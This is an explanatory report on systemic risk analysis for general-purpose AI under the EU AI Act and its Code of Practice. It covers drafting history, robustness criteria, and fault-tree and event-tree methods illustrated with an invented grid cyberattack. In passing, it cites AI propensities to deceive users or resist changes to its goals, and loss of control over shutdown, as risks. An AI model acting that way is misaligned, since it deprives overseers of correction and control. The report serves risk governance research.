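# Robust risk analysis methods for systemic risk from general-purpose AI models

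## Where the requirement comes from and what it asks

Systemic risk analysis for general-purpose AI means determining how an AI model could contribute to large-scale harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. The companies that develop the most capable AI models do this analysis before a release, and European Union law requires them to. Much of the vocabulary comes from older fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimate how probable they are. These methods are hard to apply to AI models because a reactor has a fixed design and one main purpose, while a single AI model may draft a tax letter for one user and search code for security holes for another.

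The legal duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Under the Act, a *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The company that develops such a model and places it on the market is its *provider*.

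Providers in general must supply documentation and have a copyright policy. A much smaller group has further obligations because its AI models carry *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for such a risk. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the reach of the AI models or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on one another's products. On a plain reading, the definition excludes any harm, however serious, to which a much weaker AI model would contribute just as much.

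In practice, the first test is how much computation was used to train the model, and the Act sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the independent experts who wrote the EU's guidance for these providers recalled assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties.

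Article 55(1) lists those duties. Providers must evaluate the AI model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article sets a standard for evaluation methods but none for how providers assess risk, the duty that covers all risk analysis. The more detailed text that followed has the same imbalance.

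That text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" from here on) explains how a provider can meet Article 55. The Code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance by other means. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, final text, July 2025).

### How "robust" came and went

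The Code went through three public drafts. The first appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues used the word "robust" for risk analysis in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Under Sub-Measure 9.1, signatories would use "robust risk analysis methodologies" to identify the pathways by which developing and deploying an AI model could produce a systemic risk, and to find "the probability of such risks materialising through those pathways". The probability clause is the demanding one, because an analyst who followed it could not give a single figure for "cyber risk" without showing which routes to harm the figure came from.

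The drafters did not define "robust". In the open questions they published with the draft, they asked about tiers of severity for risk analysis, but not about methods. From the outset, the discussion of quality centred on evaluations, meaning tests of the AI model itself, where the drafters asked how to put high scientific rigour into practice and what the gold standard was.

Five weeks later, Measure 8.1 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called for "rigorous" rather than "robust" methods and named risk modelling as an example. It defined pathways as series of interconnected events, conditions or factors that lead to a risk manifesting itself, but dropped the probability of each pathway. Measure 8.2 called for an estimate of the "level of risk", which could be quantitative or qualitative. The draft explained the changes as an attempt to align with existing risk management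 standards without prescribing too fixed a process. It did not comment on the change from "robust" to "rigorous".

The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues moved the pathways to harm into "systemic risk scenarios". Signatories had to write at least one scenario for each selected risk, covering both the pathways to harm and the sources of the risk. Risk modelling became an optional way of producing these scenarios. Estimation techniques had to be "rigorous and state-of-the-art", which is a questionable standard because the draft conceded, in a measure on exploratory research, that the state of the art in systemic risk assessment was "under-developed". Signatories also had to give their estimates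 as numbers where this was possible and appropriate. The draft gave the example of an AI model with an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses.

The drafters then dropped "rigorous" from risk analysis as well. The final Code, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025 according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires both risk modelling and risk estimation to be "at least state-of-the-art". Between March and July, risk modelling went from optional to compulsory, while the preference for numbers disappeared. The drafters kept "robust" for safety mitigations, such as filters and refusal training, which must withstand adversarial pressure like jailbreaking.

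### The steps in the final Code

Under the Act, *risk* is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A *scenario* is a situation in which a systemic risk might materialise, and a *pathway* is a sequence of events that leads to that situation. For example, a provider worried about attacks on electricity grids might consider a scenario in which a criminal group uses the AI model to black out a region. The pathway is the sequence of events that would have to happen, from the group getting access to the model, to it finding a weakness in the grid's software, to the operator's defences failing.

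The Code divides what the AI model contributes to such a chain into three sources of risk. A *capability* is something the model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities. A *propensity* is something it tends to do, such as deceiving users or resisting changes to its goals. *Affordances* are features of its configuration and setting, such as the tools it can use or the degree of human oversight. If a model has a dangerous capability but no propensity to use it unprompted, the pathways worth tracing are mostly those in which people misuse the model.

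The process starts with identification. Under Measure 2.1, providers list the risks that could stem from their AI model, drawing on five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), and decide which of them are systemic. Whatever that exercise yields, they must also take on four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, where the AI model lowers the barriers for malicious actors or raises the impact they can achieve
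- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers

For each identified risk, providers write scenarios (Measure 2.2). The March draft set a minimum of one scenario and listed what scenarios had to contain. The measure now requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate".

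Commitment 3 covers the analysis itself, which has five elements that may overlap and may need several rounds. Providers first gather information that does not depend on any particular AI model (3.1), from literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts or expert interviews. In the grid example, they would look up how often criminals have attacked utilities and how those attempts ended. They then evaluate the AI model (3.2). Methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the AI model than without it. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to catch behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

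The next step is risk modelling (3.3), which the glossary defines as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" through which a risk might materialise. This definition retains the first draft's reference to pathways. The drafters avoided the more common term "threat modelling" because it has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity. In their modelling, providers must build on their scenarios and take into account what they learned from the other steps.

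Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. In its examples, this can be as simple as a one-word score such as "moderate". A provider may also place the risk in a matrix ("probability: unlikely" against "impact: high"), or give a range of percentages against a range of damage in euros. A verbal label can be less misleading than a number without evidence to support it, but labels are hard to compare across providers, and it is difficult to imagine an event that would prove one wrong.

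Monitoring after release (3.5) adds new information to the analysis. Providers may collect user feedback, watch public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and study logs in ways that protect privacy. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the AI model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one that has already passed.

Finally, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable (4.1), with a safety margin for uncertainty. For the four specified risks, it must use tiers defined by the AI model's capabilities, and may also include risk estimates in the definitions. The provider has to take its whole analysis into account, but a tier can be based on the AI model's test score, with no probability of harm. This weakens the incentive to estimate risk well, because a company that has already decided the question by capability has little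 to gain from a careful probability estimate and may have something to lose.

### A standard for tests, none for the analysis

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which Samwald and colleagues divide into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is as accurate as science allows within the test setting and free of methodological flaws that could undermine it. Providers can show this by using large enough samples, checking statistical significance, or proving that test questions did not leak into the training data. A result has external validity if it is a fair proxy for how the AI model behaves outside the test. Providers can support this claim, for example, by documenting where the test setting differs from real conditions. A result is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions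 give consistent results, so that other researchers can check it.

Risk modelling and risk estimation have no equivalent standard. It is hard to read the standard for model evaluations as covering them, because Commitment 3 lists evaluation, modelling and estimation as separate elements, and most of the suggested proofs of validity make sense only for experiments run on an AI model. A provider or critic might still argue that it does, since the glossary describes a model evaluation rather loosely as a technique usable at every stage of risk assessment.

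The omission matters because even a perfect evaluation provides only part of the estimate that Measure 3.4 requires. Suppose an uplift study finds that novices with access to an AI model complete a laboratory task twice as often as novices without it. To work out the probability of an attack, someone must still estimate how many people would try, how many would fail at the stages the study left out and how often the authorities would stop them. However rigorous the study is, it doesn't provide those figures. They come from the modelling and estimation, for which the only requirement is that the method be state of the art.

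The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of such AI models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk at a given time. These definitions rank methods without naming any property that would place one above another, and what counts as best practice depends on the opinion of the regulated companies. The second draft had a more concrete test, though only for evaluations. Under it, a method was state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators available. The drafters later dropped that test, and there are now proposals devoted to how to decide whether a method is state of the art.

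Providers must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI. The report must contain the results of the risk modelling, the estimates with a justification, and the conditions under which the case for acceptability would no longer hold. Under Measure 10.1, providers must also keep a record of why they relied on a particular state-of-the-art method and produce it on request. An official can therefore ask why a company chose its method, but the text contains no criteria for judging the answer.

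A rule that fixed one risk modelling method in 2025 might have locked in a poor one, and the drafters had said openly that the field was immature. But they could have listed the properties a sound analysis should have and left the technique open. They took this approach to evaluations, which were also new and changing quickly, by defining rigour without prescribing a particular test.

### Signatories, enforcement and the AI Office

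In early 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the newsletter item *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter relevant to this report, and Meta had not signed. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties, which have applied to new AI models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, following the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can request information, seek access to AI models and order recalls.

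The US states of California and New York have similar laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks from January 2027. Neither state prescribes a method of risk analysis.

The chairs who led the drafting wanted the AI Office to supplement the Code with continuing guidance on how to comply. Its public contributions on risk modelling have so far been indirect, and concern the evidence that goes into an analysis more than how to combine it. In June 2026, it called for experts to help it decide what qualifications and independence outside evaluators need, in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with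 the signatories on 17 July, the AI Office presented post-release usage data as an input to risk assessment, to complement pre-release tests.

The AI Office has also been paying for risk models of its own. Its tender for technical help is worth €9.08 million and has six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots cover particular risks, namely the four specified in the Code and a group that the Commission calls sociotechnical. For each of these five, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it would supply threat models,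 benchmarks and assessments of frontier AI models. If the AI Office publishes the risk models, providers will have an official example to compare with their own. It may not publish them, since the new evaluation tools are to stay private to the Commission under the same tender.

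## Five things "robust" can mean

Suppose the AI Office publishes its risk model for cyber offence, and a provider finds that the official probability of a major attack is ten times its own. One of the two teams may have missed a route to harm. They may have made different assumptions, for instance about how many criminals would attempt an attack, or interpreted the same evidence differently. One of the figures may be wrong, or the official risk model may fit a different kind of AI model from the provider's. Calling a method "robust" could mean that it guards against any one of these problems, and it may do nothing about the others.

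*Coverage* is the share of the important pathways that an analysis has found. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would require a list of the pathways nobody has thought of. Aven and Zio's *Knowledge in Risk Assessment and Management* (2018) gives the example of a hamlet on a Norwegian fjord, where a rockslide could cause a tidal wave. Four imaginary analysts disagree about when the list of dangers is complete. One stops at everything she knows of, a second adds an underwater landslide, a third removes the rain and the fishing boats as negligible, and a fourth wants an entry called "Other". Adding that entry makes any list complete by definition, but it doesn't help the villagers identify the dangers they have overlooked.

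A practical test of coverage is to compare the list with past accidents or with a list made by a separate team. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019), a study of a method for oil and gas installations, describes both comparisons, along with review by technical experts. Past accidents might show that a method is good at finding faulty components but poor at finding human error. General-purpose AI has caused few disasters so far, so providers depend more on comparison with a separate team's list.

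*Sensitivity* is how much the result changes when an input or an assumption changes. To test it, analysts change one assumption, hold the rest fixed and recalculate. Aven and Zio describe risk analysts who should have done this for a liquefied natural gas plant that an operator wanted to build within a few hundred metres of a residential area. The analysts assumed that if a passing ship struck a tanker at the quay, sparks from the collision would ignite the escaping gas at once. On that assumption no gas cloud could drift towards the houses, so they didn't model one. Critics objected that none of the studies had tested what would happen if the gas did not ignite immediately.

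Low sensitivity is not always good, however. *A framework for risk analysis of maritime transportation systems* (Goerlandt and Montewka, 2015) models the risk of oil spills from tanker collisions. Its results depend heavily on whether the tanker struck the other ship or was struck, as they should, because only a struck tanker spills oil in the model. Sensitivity is a problem when the results depend on assumptions that have little evidence behind them.

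*Reproducibility* is whether repeating the analysis gives the same result. Ideally, the people who repeat it haven't seen the first answer. *Validity* is whether the analysis describes what it sets out to describe. The natural way to test a probability is to count how often the event happens, but this doesn't work for rare events. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) points out that if engineers predict one accident in a million years, a plant's forty-year lifetime without an accident is negligible evidence that they were right. A plant a thousand times more dangerous would still have about a 96% chance of running for forty years without an accident.

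*Transfer* means that a method or result that holds for one system also holds for another. Analysts simplify by leaving out whatever has little influence on the results they need. BINUS University's *Validity and Quality Aspects of a Risk Assessment* (2020), an extract from a textbook by Rausand and Haugen, warns that a different decision may make the omitted parts matter, even if the system is the same. Engineers have had this problem when they used a design-stage analysis to support a system's operation. A provider would face it if it gave a chatbot tools to act on its own, because the old risk model might contain only pathways in which a person carries out each step. To test for transfer, analysts can check each old assumption against the new system, then redo part of the analysis from scratch and compare the results.

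### Aven and Heide's criteria

Reproducibility and validity each combine several demands, which Aven and Heide (2009) separated in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*. "Reliability" is their word for reproducibility. It has three grades, each of them a matter of degree:

- R1: rerunning the same methods gives the same results
- R2: different teams get identical results when they use the same methods and data
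- R3: different teams get identical results when they share only the scope and objectives, and may choose their own methods and data

They also set four criteria for validity:

- V1: the risk numbers are accurate compared with the underlying true risk
- V2: the probabilities adequately describe the assessor's uncertainty about the unknown quantities
- V3: the assessment of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of knowledge, is complete
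- V4: the analysis addresses the right quantities

A spreadsheet meets R1 because it gives the same output for the same inputs, even when those inputs are poor. A panel of experts may not meet it, because people can answer the same question differently a month later. An official who wanted to compare estimates from two providers would need something close to R3, because the Code lets each provider choose its own methods and data.

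V3 is hard to meet in a large analysis. The risk models for the gas plant had hundreds of parameters. In practice, according to Aven and Zio, analysts commonly put uncertainty ranges on a selection of the parameters, so the range around the final figure reflects only part of what they don't know. V4 concerns the choice of what to estimate. In the example of the electricity grid, an analyst could estimate how many households will lose power next year, which somebody will be able to count. Or she could estimate the average number over an imaginary population of similar years, which nobody will ever observe. Aven and Zio prefer the observable quantity because its meaning is clear. (Goerlandt and Montewka adapted these criteria and numbered them differently, so a "V1" in their work means something else.)

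### Two meanings of probability

V1 assumes there is a true risk for the numbers to match. Whether there is one depends on what "probability" means. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Fundamental Principles* (2020) distinguish two meanings. A *frequentist* probability is the fraction of times an event would occur if the situation could repeat infinitely often. A *subjective* probability is a degree of belief.

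The frequentist definition suits a type of valve that thousands of factories use. The valve has a true failure rate that doesn't depend on the analyst's judgment, and an estimate is valid if it is close to that rate. But no one can repeat next year many times with the same AI model, criminals and power grid, so the analyst has to imagine a population of similar years and justify treating it as representative. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) calls a probability of this kind "a mind-constructed quantity".

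On the subjective view, a probability of 0.1 means that the assessor is as unsure of the event as of drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. No correct value exists independently of the assessor, so V2 applies instead of V1, and the question is whether 0.1 fairly expresses what the assessor knows. Likewise, an assessor who answers "between 0.05 and 0.3" is declining to be more precise, not bracketing a true probability.

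Many engineers combine the two by using a probability distribution to express their beliefs about an unknown frequency. Rae and colleagues report that Aven and Heide concluded that traditional frequency-based analysis is unlikely to meet the accuracy criterion (V1) in practice, and that the combined approach definitely will not.

The choice between a frequentist and a subjective view of probability also affects how much reproducibility matters. For a frequentist, two teams with different answers can't both be right. Aven and Zio, who take the subjective view, argue that analysts should not aim for identical results across teams, because the teams know different things and a good analysis may need to reflect that. This is persuasive as long as each team discloses what it knew and assumed. Otherwise, an official who receives two different numbers can't tell whether the teams knew different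 things or one was careless.

To meet V2, Aven and Zio recommend that assessors follow the rules of probability and update their figures consistently as evidence arrives. Assessors should also compare their figures with observed rates where these exist, train against known biases and record the basis of every number. Aven and Zio consider V2 met if assessors follow such a standard. That seems lenient, since a panel could follow every step and still share a mistaken view of how attacks happen. Compliance can also be impossible to check. Goerlandt and Montewka took some of their subjective probabilities from the literature and did not know how the original assessors had arrived at them.

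Aven and Zio don't expect professional analysts to bias their work on purpose, because doing so would damage their reputations. But they concede that analysts working for a plant operator would probably not report that their approach hides important uncertainties, because this would not be in the client's interest. The concern applies at least as much to AI providers, because they analyse their own models.

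Rosqvist (2010) replied to Aven and Heide in *On the validation of risk analysis*. He confirmed part of their reading of the validity criteria and suggested changes, especially for systems where accidents are improbable but severe. His central idea is that validation has to address the expert's mental model, the picture of the system from which the expert derives a probability.

This matters most for rare events, where there are hardly any accidents to count. Suppose two experts both put the chance of a successful attack on a grid at 1%. One thinks few criminals have the skills, while the other thinks the grid's defences would stop even skilled ones. Someone who saw only their estimates would think they agreed, but if a new AI model gives criminals the skills, the first expert should raise her estimate sharply and the second hardly at all.

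Analysts can test a risk model without waiting for an accident. The waters that Goerlandt and Montewka studied had no reported accidental tanker spills from 1998 to 2014, so they changed the conditions in their risk model and checked whether the results moved in a sensible direction. The expected spill measure was higher for laden tankers (55.9) than for tankers without cargo (1.3), as it should be. This test can expose an absurd risk model, but a model that passes may still have every figure too low by the same factor.

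### What users claim for the numbers

In a book on quantitative risk assessment, Aven (2011) applied the reliability and validity criteria to three cases. He found that risk assessments do not in general satisfy them, and that how far they do depends partly on the aim of the assessment. Rae and colleagues looked at what real assessments were for and worked out three claims that people must believe about the numbers to use them in that way.

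The strongest meaning is *real-world accuracy*, where the estimate of total risk is accurate and precise enough to lead to correct decisions. This corresponds to V1, which Rae and colleagues judge to be false. They reason that an accurate method must be precise, and that a precise method must give similar answers when different people apply it. Disagreement between teams can therefore refute accuracy, though agreement wouldn't prove it. In exercises with several teams, the estimates often differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The teams shared their data but could choose their methods, which puts these exercises somewhere between R2 and R3. The exercises are strong evidence against trusting whichever number a company happens to produce, but weaker evidence against any single method.

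*Cost-effective usefulness* is the claim that putting numbers on risk improves safety measurably more than similar work without numbers. Rae and colleagues consider this plausible but unproven. Numbers may help engineers set priorities and notice where they lack evidence, even if the total risk estimate is wrong. But no one has tested the claim in a controlled comparison, and *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) also notes that there is little research on validity, given how widely industry uses these methods.

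The weakest claim is *usefulness*, that the analysis has some benefit. Rae and colleagues find this believable but a weak defence, because the analysis is slow and expensive, and the same money might buy more safety elsewhere.

A provider that looks for the weakest point in its safeguards needs only one of the usefulness claims, because several analyses with very different totals could each reveal a different weakness. A provider that releases an AI model because its estimate of the risk is below a limit relies on the estimate's accuracy.

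How accurate a risk analysis must be depends on the margin between its estimate and the limit. In an example from Rae and colleagues, an aircraft system must have fewer than 1 dangerous fault per million flight hours, and analysts estimate 0.8. If the true rate is more than a quarter above the estimate, the system fails the requirement. If the method can be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate must be below 1 per 10 million hours. If it can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the estimate must be below 1 per billion hours, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would support such a figure.

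### Robust enough for which decision

No provider can maximise all five properties at once, because they conflict. A method that rates every risk as "moderate" is perfectly reproducible, insensitive to its assumptions and equally applicable to any AI model, but it is useless. Very wide intervals are seldom wrong, but they rarely help anyone make a decision. Each pathway added to improve coverage needs its own inputs, often with little evidence behind them, and gives teams more to disagree about. If a regulator gave every provider the same table of inputs, their estimates would be more alike, but any mistake in the table would affect all of them.

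It makes more sense to call an analysis robust in relation to a decision, meaning that the errors the method is likely to make wouldn't change the verdict. Suppose the estimate is *p*, the limit is *L*, and the method can be wrong by a factor of *k* in either direction. A verdict of "acceptable" is robust if *k* × *p* is below *L*, and a verdict of "unacceptable" is robust if *p* / *k* is above *L*. Otherwise, the analysis hasn't settled the question. For example, if an estimate of 1% could be wrong by a factor of ten, the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. That is enough to show that the risk is below a limit of 20%, but not whether it is below 2%.

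Some decisions need much less accuracy than others. If one safeguard would stop half of all attacks and another would stop four fifths, the second prevents more harm whether criminals make ten attempts a year or ten thousand. The number of attempts may be the most uncertain figure in the analysis, but it doesn't change the ranking.

A newly discovered pathway to harm can only add to the total probability of harm. It could therefore overturn a finding that an AI model is safe, but not a finding that the known pathways already make the model too dangerous to release. So a provider that wants to release a model needs better coverage of the pathways than a critic who wants to stop the release.

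Goerlandt and Montewka's tanker study shows how an analysis can be robust for one conclusion but not for a slightly broader one. The authorities in the Gulf of Finland had the capacity to handle a spill of 30,000 tonnes. Larger spills through a damaged hull were very unlikely, and this general pattern held when the analysts tried alternative hypotheses, so they could argue that the capacity was sufficient for that kind of damage. But a collision can also lead to fire, explosion or sinking. The evidence on these was poor and the spills could be larger, so the argument did not extend to collisions in general.

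A list of likely errors can be incomplete. Aven, Andersen and colleagues describe robust decisions as ones that work acceptably over a range of probabilities and consequences, but warn that the range reflects current knowledge and may leave out an important source of risk. However widely analysts at the gas plant varied the size of the leak, their risk model would not have shown a gas cloud drifting towards the houses as long as it assumed that the gas always ignited immediately after a collision.

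Providers could make their analyses easier to judge by stating, beside each verdict, how large an error would reverse it and which assumptions they did not vary. This information fits naturally in the Model Report, next to the conditions for acceptability.

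## How pathway analysis works in nuclear, aviation and chemical safety

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry have long had to estimate the probability of accidents that are too rare to count. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) equates this limit to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. No manufacturer can test a plane for that long. But valves, pumps and sensors fail often enough for engineers to keep statistics on them. Engineers therefore break an accident down into small events, estimate the probability of each and combine the results.

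The methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts. She can start with an initial event and ask what might follow, start with a harm and ask what could cause it, or go through the system part by part and ask what could go wrong in each.

### Event trees

An *event tree* works forward from an *initiating event*. The analyst lists, in order, everything that could stop the event from ending in harm, such as an alarm, a backup pump or an operator's response. The tree splits at each one into a branch for success and a branch for failure, and each route through the tree is a pathway. If the analyst knows how often the initiating event occurs and how probable each branch is, she can calculate the frequency of each outcome.

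Consider again the criminals who want to black out a region. Suppose they make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has to get through four steps. (The numbers are invented, here and wherever this example returns.)

| Step | Probability of success, if the earlier steps succeeded | Attempts a year that fail here | Attempts a year that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Break into the grid operator's office network | 0.3 | 7 | 3 |
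| 2. Move from there to the computers that control the grid | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 3. Work out commands that would cut the power | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4. Black out the region despite the operator's defences | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

An attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.003. Ten attempts a year therefore produce 0.03 successful attacks a year, or about one every 33 years.

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.5 in step 3 applies only to criminals who have already reached the control computers, and they are probably more skilled than most. If the analyst asked experts what share of all criminals could work out the commands, they might say 0.05, and her final estimate would be ten times too low. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) uses conditional probabilities in the same way for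 a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel. The analyst first estimates the probability of a leak, then the probability that a leak is large enough to explode, and then the probability that something ignites a leak of that size.

An event tree covers only what follows from its initiating event. An employee who already has access to the control computers would start at step 3, so the tree above has no branch for him. The branches usually allow only success or failure, so the analyst has to decide whether an attack that cuts off one village for ten minutes counts as a success.

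### Fault trees

A *fault tree* starts from the harm, called the *top event*, and works backward to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The standard text is the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published and NASA later updated for aerospace.

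The analyst needs a description of the system's design and an exact definition of the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues use a pipe with two valves in a row to show that different top events can give the same system very different fault trees. If the top event is that no water reaches the far end, any one of three faults is enough, because either valve could block the flow or the supply could fail. If the top event is that water reaches the far end when it shouldn't, three faults must occur together, with the source releasing water and both valves letting it through.

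The analyst starts at the top event and works down one step at a time, looking only for the immediate causes of each event. If a relay sends no signal, for example, either it received no input, or it received an input and failed to pass it on. An analyst who jumps straight to the missing input will overlook the fault inside the relay. The analyst stops at *basic events*, which she does not break down further.

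*Gates* connect each event to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the event above, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur.

Step 1 of the attack is an OR gate if the criminals have two ways into the office network. Suppose a stolen password would get them in with probability 0.2 and an unpatched server with probability 0.125, independently of each other. They fail only if both routes fail, so the probability that they get in is

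1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.125) = 0.3

Adding the two probabilities would give 0.325, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the attempts in which both routes would have worked.

Step 4 is an AND gate. The region loses power only if the operator's monitoring misses the intrusion (0.2) and the emergency response then fails to stop the outage from spreading (0.5). The probability of both is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

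A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that is sufficient to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The whole attack has two minimal cut sets. One contains the stolen password, the move to the control computers, the right commands, the missed detection and the failed response, and has a probability of 0.002. The other has the unpatched server in place of the stolen password, and has a probability of 0.00125. Analysts typically add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, which here gives 0.00325 instead of the exact 0.003. Any error from adding them is always an overestimate, and it is tiny when the events are rare.

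Cut sets are useful even without numbers. If a cut set contains only one event, a single failure can cause the harm, and engineers know what to fix first. With numbers, they can also rank the basic events. Eliminating stolen passwords would reduce successful attacks from 0.03 to 0.0125 a year, while patching every server would reduce them only to 0.02. If the monitoring stopped working altogether, successful attacks would rise to 0.15 a year.

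A fault tree can look more complete than it is because, as Stamatelatos and colleagues warn, it contains only the faults the analyst considered realistic. They also report that analysts generally leave out *errors of commission*, in which someone takes a wrong action rather than omitting a right one, because there is no clear limit to the wrong actions a person could take. Adding detail doesn't solve this problem and can make the tree's probability estimates worse. A valve, for example, has more than a hundred parts, and most of them have little or no failure data. Engineers have more often put too much detail in their trees than too little.

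### Probabilistic risk assessment and bow-ties

In a *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), analysts use event trees to set out what could follow from each initiating event, and fault trees to calculate the probabilities at the branches. For a reactor, an event tree might start with a broken coolant pipe and branch on whether the emergency cooling starts. A fault tree would then trace how the emergency cooling could fail, down to individual pumps and their power supplies. The assessment produces a list of accident sequences, the frequency of each, and a ranking of the events that contribute most. The first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

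A large PRA contains many trees, and the same event can appear in several of them. If analysts give one power supply two different names, the software treats its failure as two independent failures, and the accident looks much less likely than it is.

NASA was late to adopt PRA. Early in the Apollo project, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that this result discouraged the agency from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986, and that it relied mostly on qualitative methods in the meantime.

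A *bow-tie diagram* shows causes and consequences in one picture. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a fault tree and an event tree on either side of a critical event. For the grid, the critical event could be criminals gaining control of the operator's computers. The stolen password and the unpatched server would be on the left, and outages of different sizes on the right. Analysts then draw the *barriers* across the lines, such as a second login check on the left and the emergency response on the right.

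A bow-tie diagram makes it easy to spot a pathway with no barrier, and managers can read it without training in probability. But three barriers on a line can give a false sense of security, because the diagram doesn't show whether all three depend on the same control room.

### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying two failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, or if the second probability takes the first failure into account. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails with probability 0.01 when needed. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. But identical pumps may have the same design flaw, or the same technician may have serviced both badly. Engineers call failures that share a cause *common-cause failures*. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of check valves that someone installed backwards and nobody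 tested afterwards.

The most common way to include them is the *beta-factor* model. If *Q* is the total failure probability of each component, the analyst assumes that a fraction β of its failures come from a cause that disables both components at once. The probability that both fail is then approximately

β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that both pumps fail separately. If a tenth of the pumps' failures are shared, the result is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the estimate for independent pumps.

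Nearly all of the 0.0011 comes from the shared term, so adding a third identical pump would only reduce the probability to about 0.0010. An analyst who assumed independence would expect one in a million. The gap is wider for more reliable components. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, three components each fail with probability 0.001 and only 1% of failures are shared, yet the system fails 10,000 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

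Analysts usually estimate β from records of similar components failing together. Such records may not exist for a new kind of system.

In the grid attack, the monitoring and the emergency response are too different for a single β to fit them well, but they could still fail together. Criminals who have silenced the alarms may also have cut the engineers' view of the network. If the response fails with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5 when the monitoring has missed the intrusion, step 4 has a probability of 0.16 and the rate of successful attacks rises from 0.03 to 0.048 a year.

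### HAZOP and failure modes

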